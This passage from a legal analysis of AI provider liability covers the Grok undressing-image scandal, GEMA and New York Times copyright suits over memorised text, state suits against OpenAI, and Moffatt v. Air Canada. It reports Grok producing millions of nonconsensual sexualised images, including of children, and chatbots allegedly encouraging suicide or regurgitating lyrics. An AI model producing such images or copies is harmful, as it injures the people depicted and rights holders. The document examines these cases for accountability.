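Claims about missing age checks or inadequate testing avoid much of this difficulty, because a court could require age checks and adequate testing without dictating what ChatGPT says. The Raines also want the refusal rule restored, which would regulate content much more directly.

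### Laws that limit a provider's excuses

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, when Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes.

In the lamp shop example, AB 316 would stop both the shop and the provider from arguing that the assistant decided by itself to redirect a parcel. They could still blame the thief, dispute what caused the loss, or say that they couldn't have foreseen it, because the law keeps those defences. It would therefore have little effect on OpenAI's main argument in *Raine*, which blames the user and not the model. Adam also died before the law took effect, so the parties could dispute whether it applies.

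The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. For products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, it expressly covers software, even when customers only reach it online. That settles much of the argument about whether a chatbot is a product, but the directive's introduction excludes pure information, such as the contents of an e-book. Companies may therefore still argue that a harmful answer is bad information rather than the result of defective software.

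The directive also changes what each side must prove:

| Issue | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| Evidence held by the company | A court can order disclosure if the claim is plausible, and presume a defect if the company refuses |
| Technically complex products | A court can presume a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows they are likely |
| Misuse | A court considers reasonably foreseeable use when it decides whether a product is defective |
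| The injured person's own fault | A court can reduce or refuse compensation |
| Terms of use | A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability |

Although the company can rebut these presumptions, they would help a family that can see what a chatbot wrote but not how the provider trained or tested it. The "sole risk" clause would have no effect on such a claim, and a misuse defence would have to rest on what the user actually did.

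The starting date may cause disputes, because providers keep changing hosted models after launch. Under the directive, a substantial modification can amount to a new product, but judges will have to decide which updates count as substantial.

### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits, hired the same outside lawyers, and used many identical passages. Florida, which had sued in June, also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

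According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting with violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

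The misuse defence is less useful against these suits. A state that alleges deception has to show that OpenAI misled consumers, but usually doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Section 230 also doesn't apply well to claims about OpenAI's own advertising. The states point out that OpenAI gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, which could undermine an argument that teenagers needed a parent's consent to use it.

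OpenAI's better answer is that general statements about safety aren't promises that ChatGPT will never fail, and that the company has published warnings about its models' limits. But one of those warnings, the August 2025 statement about long conversations, came more than four months after Adam died.

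## Grok's altered photographs and ChatGPT's song lyrics

In *Raine*, the user who broke OpenAI's rules was also the person who died. When a request harms somebody else, the provider can also argue that the user, rather than the company, made the output. This argument is central to two disputes. In one, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs. In the other, a German music society sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics.

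### Millions of images in nine days

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone could reply to a stranger's post and ask Grok to change the photo in it, and Grok's account would publish the result. In late December 2025, users began asking it to put women and children in bikinis or sexual poses. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. From then through 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

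Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of these images, or 41 per cent of the total, were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to pick out images of women and the other to judge whether those were sexual, and people then checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about three million in total, a higher figure partly because the Center included men and children.

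The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The legal status of these images is less certain, because the Center counted swimwear as sexualised and laws on child abuse images are often narrower.

Neither estimate measured consent, but *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) offers indirect evidence from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. In 97.5 per cent of the replies that called on Grok, the person replying had not written the original post. Although some of these replies only asked Grok a question, the figure suggests that few of the people who posted photos had asked for the edits.

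### What xAI changed and what testers found

On 2 January, Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). Heise online's *X fails to intervene* found that the edits still worked a day later. TechSpot reported that X also warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The warning treated the user as the author and Grok as a tool, and did nothing to stop Grok from making the images.

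On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism (2026) noted that subscribers could still use it to undress people in photographs, and that users could still do so for free on Grok's website. xAI justified the limit as a way to stop anonymous abuse. Payment details do make users easier to trace, but the limit also meant that X was charging for the feature.

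On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether.

Conger and colleagues found that, after the block, Grok's public account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still accepted such requests. Guardian journalists used the standalone app to make clips of real women stripping to bikinis and then posted them on X, Diciu reported for LBC. A Verge reporter got Grok to undress him in photos without paying, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still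 undresses men*.

Reuters ran the most informative test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other, said that the people shown had not agreed, and asked for sexual or humiliating versions. In mid-January Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, including 17 where the reporters had said they would use the image to degrade the person. In late January it complied with 29 of 43. The drop from 82 to 67 per cent could be chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything.

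The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. Nobody needed a jailbreak to get the images from Grok, so xAI can't argue, as OpenAI does in *Raine*, that these users got around a working safeguard.

AI Forensics, which published Bouchaud's report, examined 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). The finding shows what people used Grok for, but many of the images may not have depicted real people. In June, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still hosted on Grok, and xAI removed the links, according to *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

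### Investigations in Britain and the EU

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not do the same for images that people made with the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. The Act does not cover an image that Grok makes in a private chat unless the image is pornographic, in which case it requires age checks. The same image comes under the Act once somebody posts it on X.

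Other British laws cover some of what the Act leaves out. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, so prosecutors can charge the person who types the request. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating X and xAI. Its investigation includes whether Grok had proper safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

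Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no provisional finding. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside the child-protection part after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

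The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation had no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argued that X should have foreseen the problem. X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely tied to it. That seems right at least for the account that published the images on X.

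The EU has already fined X €120 million over other matters, including its blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has yet penalized X over Grok.

### Lawsuits in the United States

California's attorney general ordered X and xAI on 16 January to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images. Several women have brought a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes of them. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but did not decide who is liable.

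xAI has also gone to court against users. It sued one in July over illegal images, while facing suits over the same problem itself, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out. It is suing Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who had taken it to court in New York over Grok images of her. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports its claim that she broke the terms of service by suing there.

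Terms of service are a weak defence in these cases. In a separate privacy suit, a judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably clear notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. A woman who has never used X or Grok has not agreed to those terms at all.

Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports on another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive images back into its training. If the plaintiffs prove this, xAI will find it much harder to attribute the images to users alone.

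### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, and AI-generated child abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Act's text forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that generates such material (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

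| Who | What the ban means for them |
|---|---|
| Provider | May not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material |
| Business or public body using a system | May not use it to make such material |
| Private individual | The Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity, so criminal law matters more |

Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. The word "adequate" matters because no filter stops every attempt, so a rule that banned any system capable of producing a forbidden image could ban most image generators. A system that complies with 45 of 55 plain requests would fail almost any reading of "adequate", but regulators will have to decide how much resistance to a determined attacker is enough.

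The ban also may not cover much of what Grok produced. For adults, it applies to images of "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities". An unwanted picture of a colleague in a bikini can be humiliating without clearly showing either. Reuters' reporters asked for images of this kind and avoided full nudity, which US law on intimate images is more likely to cover.

Enforcement has barely begun. A day after the start date, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it hasn't enforced those it has. The ban will help only if regulators act against the sites, but it does add something to the existing rules. It applies to the image generator itself, including one that people use in private, while the Commission's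 case against X concerns a social network.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

Users of Grok supplied the photo and described the change, but the ChatGPT lyrics case involved much less user input. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. Its evidence came from simple prompts that named a song and asked for the words. ChatGPT answered with lyrics that were wholly or largely correct.

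OpenAI argued that its models don't store copies of particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user enters a prompt, so the user makes the output and should be responsible for it.

On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I rejected both arguments. It compared the replies with the songs and found the matches too long and complex to be coincidence. The models had memorised the lyrics, and the court treated this as copying. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception does not cover keeping whole lyrics in a model.

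The court then held OpenAI responsible for the replies. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained and run the models, and was responsible for their design and for what they had memorised. Because the prompts were simple and the words came from the models, the court found that the models had the decisive influence on the output. GEMA lost only a secondary claim, about ChatGPT attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters.

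A comparison with a photocopier best supports the court. A customer who copies a songbook supplies the songbook, so it makes sense to hold the customer responsible rather than the copier's manufacturer. But ChatGPT already contained the lyrics, and the user only asked for them.

OpenAI's position has some merit, since the user picks the song and knows that the words belong to someone else. The court's reasoning also needs a limit. If generating the words were enough to make OpenAI responsible, it would be responsible even when a user pasted in a song and asked ChatGPT to repeat it. The court avoided this result by relying on the simple prompts and on OpenAI's choice of training data, reasons that would not apply to a pasted song.

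OpenAI appealed the judgment, and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). That month the same court ruled for GEMA on most points against Suno, which makes a music generator, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*. The case concerned six songs, including "Atemlos", which was also in the OpenAI case. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages, but according to *KI-Urteil* the court has not finally settled the damages. Suno can appeal.

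### The New York Times and the disputed prompts

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages of its articles. The newspaper had obtained these by giving the model the opening of an article and letting it continue. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that the Times had "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by including lengthy excerpts. In court, OpenAI accused the Times of paying someone to hack its products and said this had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The Times answered that it had used the products only to look for evidence of copying.

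OpenAI's description of the prompts is partly fair. Few readers would paste in the first half of an article to get the second, since anyone who has the first half can usually get the rest. But the complaint also includes a conversation much closer to GEMA's prompts, in which a user says a paywall is blocking an article, asks ChatGPT for the first paragraph, and then asks for the next.

If a user enters three paragraphs of an article and the model returns the next five word for word, those five must have come from the model, even if the prompt was manipulative. An elaborate prompt does show that ordinary users will rarely see the same output, so it bears more on how much harm the copying does, and on whether OpenAI helped its users infringe, than on whether the model contains the article. Ordinary users' conversations would be better evidence of how often the copying happens, and in January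 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

American law may favor OpenAI's argument more than German law does. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court whose decisions bind Stein held that when a cable company's customers pressed a button to record programs on the company's computers, the customers made the copies. OpenAI can argue that users likewise make the copies when they enter prompts. However, the cable customers chose from programs that television channels were broadcasting, and the cable company had not built a system that could reproduce the programs by itself.

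The Times also argues that even if users do the copying, OpenAI contributes to it. In April 2025 Stein let that claim proceed because the Times had plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew or had reason to know of infringement by users. No court has yet decided whether the prompts were ordinary use or manipulation.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A business that puts a chatbot on its website faces a similar question, usually without any dispute about the prompt. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

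In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was reliable and another was not.

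The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. If the lamp shop's assistant tells a customer that she can return a lamp within 90 days, the shop probably has to honor that promise even though the provider's model wrote it. The shop may then try to recover the money from the provider under their contract.

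The result should be different if the customer forged the assistant's earlier replies or tricked it into making the promise. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless and he had reasonably relied on what it told him, but a customer who wrote the promise herself has not relied on anything the shop told her.

### Who determines an output

Courts and regulators have looked at how much of the output came from the user, whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and who could have prevented it.

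| Dispute | What the user supplied | What the system supplied | Warning the company had | What the company could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | A photo and a short request | A realistic altered body | A "spicy" mode since August 2025; complaints within days | Refuse, as rival chatbots did |
| GEMA | A song title | The lyrics | Research on memorised text since 2020 | License the songs or filter replies for known lyrics |
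| New York Times | Often the start of an article | The following paragraphs | The same research | License the articles or filter replies |
| Moffatt | An ordinary question | A false refund rule | Air Canada knew its own policy | Check the chatbot's answers against the policy |

The user's share of the output is by itself a poor guide to who is responsible. By that measure, Grok's users look more responsible than ChatGPT's, because they chose both the victim and the humiliation, while someone who asks for a lyric chooses only a title. Yet xAI's position is hardly better than OpenAI's. Three rivals refused the same prompts that produced images from Grok, so xAI's choices determined whether the images were made.

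Both companies could have foreseen these problems, and that counts against them. In 2020, researchers, some of them at OpenAI, extracted passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. xAI may not have expected millions of images in nine days, but by the second week of January it could not have been surprised by more.

The ability to prevent harm is the most useful of the three tests, but only if it accounts for how much effort prevention takes and how much it affects honest users. Refusing to undress strangers in photographs affects honest users very little, and searching for known lyrics is easy, although the search would miss a paraphrase. Catching a user who has hidden a forbidden request in a cipher is much harder, so the case for blaming the user alone is stronger there.

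Both the provider and the user can be held responsible. Britain can prosecute the person who asked for an image and also fine X for failing to limit its spread. A lawyer quoted by The Independent suggested that xAI could face criminal liability if someone proved that it had deliberately set Grok up to make such images.

Relying on punishing users is also less practical than changing the feature. Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images came from about 8,500 people, whom the police would have to identify and prosecute one at a time. xAI greatly reduced the number of new images on X with a single change to who could use the feature.
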